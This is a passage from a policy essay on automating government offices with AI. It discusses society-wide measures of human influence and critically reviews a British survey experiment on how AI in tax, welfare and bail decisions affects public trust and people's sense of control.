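This argument doesn't justify a higher threshold for a single benefits office, which could become fully automated without making the state independent of its citizens. The danger is that every office could pass the same test separately and the government could still end up needing hardly anyone. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence across society, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems. A legislature could track government decisions in a similar way and limit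 automation first in the police and army, where the power to refuse orders matters most.

### Does it matter that people feel less in control?

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how people in Britain react to AI in government. The experiment recruited 1,201 people from an online panel, chosen to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation, and the analysis covered 1,198 of them. Each participant read three descriptions, one each about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. For each topic, participants were randomly assigned a description of human staff, of AI and its benefits, or of AI, its benefits and one of three risks. They then answered questions about trust in government and whether people were losing control over decisions.

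| Description | Average sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human staff | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but the state can't manage without it | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but nobody understands its decisions | 5.43 |

When people read only about the benefits of AI, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, even though they felt less in control. When they also read about a risk, trust fell below the level for human staff, and between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI.

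These results are less informative about AI than they look. The descriptions of risks were alarming, and one called the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No participant read about a human office with the same faults, such as ignoring appeals or hiding its legal advice, and people might have reacted just as badly to one. The comparison between human staff and AI described with its benefits is cleaner, and it showed a much smaller loss of control. Wuttke and colleagues also note that the scenarios were hypothetical and the participants weren't a random sample of the population.

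Feeling in control isn't the same as having control. Claimants might feel secure with a friendly caseworker whose decisions nobody checks, and uneasy about an AI office that responds to every change in the law. Unease alone also can't make a stricter threshold fair. If a majority felt less in control when immigrants staffed the benefits office, that wouldn't justify holding those officials to a higher standard.

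But public attitudes are relevant to how a government introduces AI staff. People may cooperate less with an office they don't trust and answer its questions less honestly, and fears about appeals are a good reason to make appeals easier. Voters can also legitimately influence the threshold, since the definition of meaningful human control doesn't set one. To decide, they would need to know how many wrong decisions a stricter threshold would prevent, and how many more the human office would make before an AI office could meet it.
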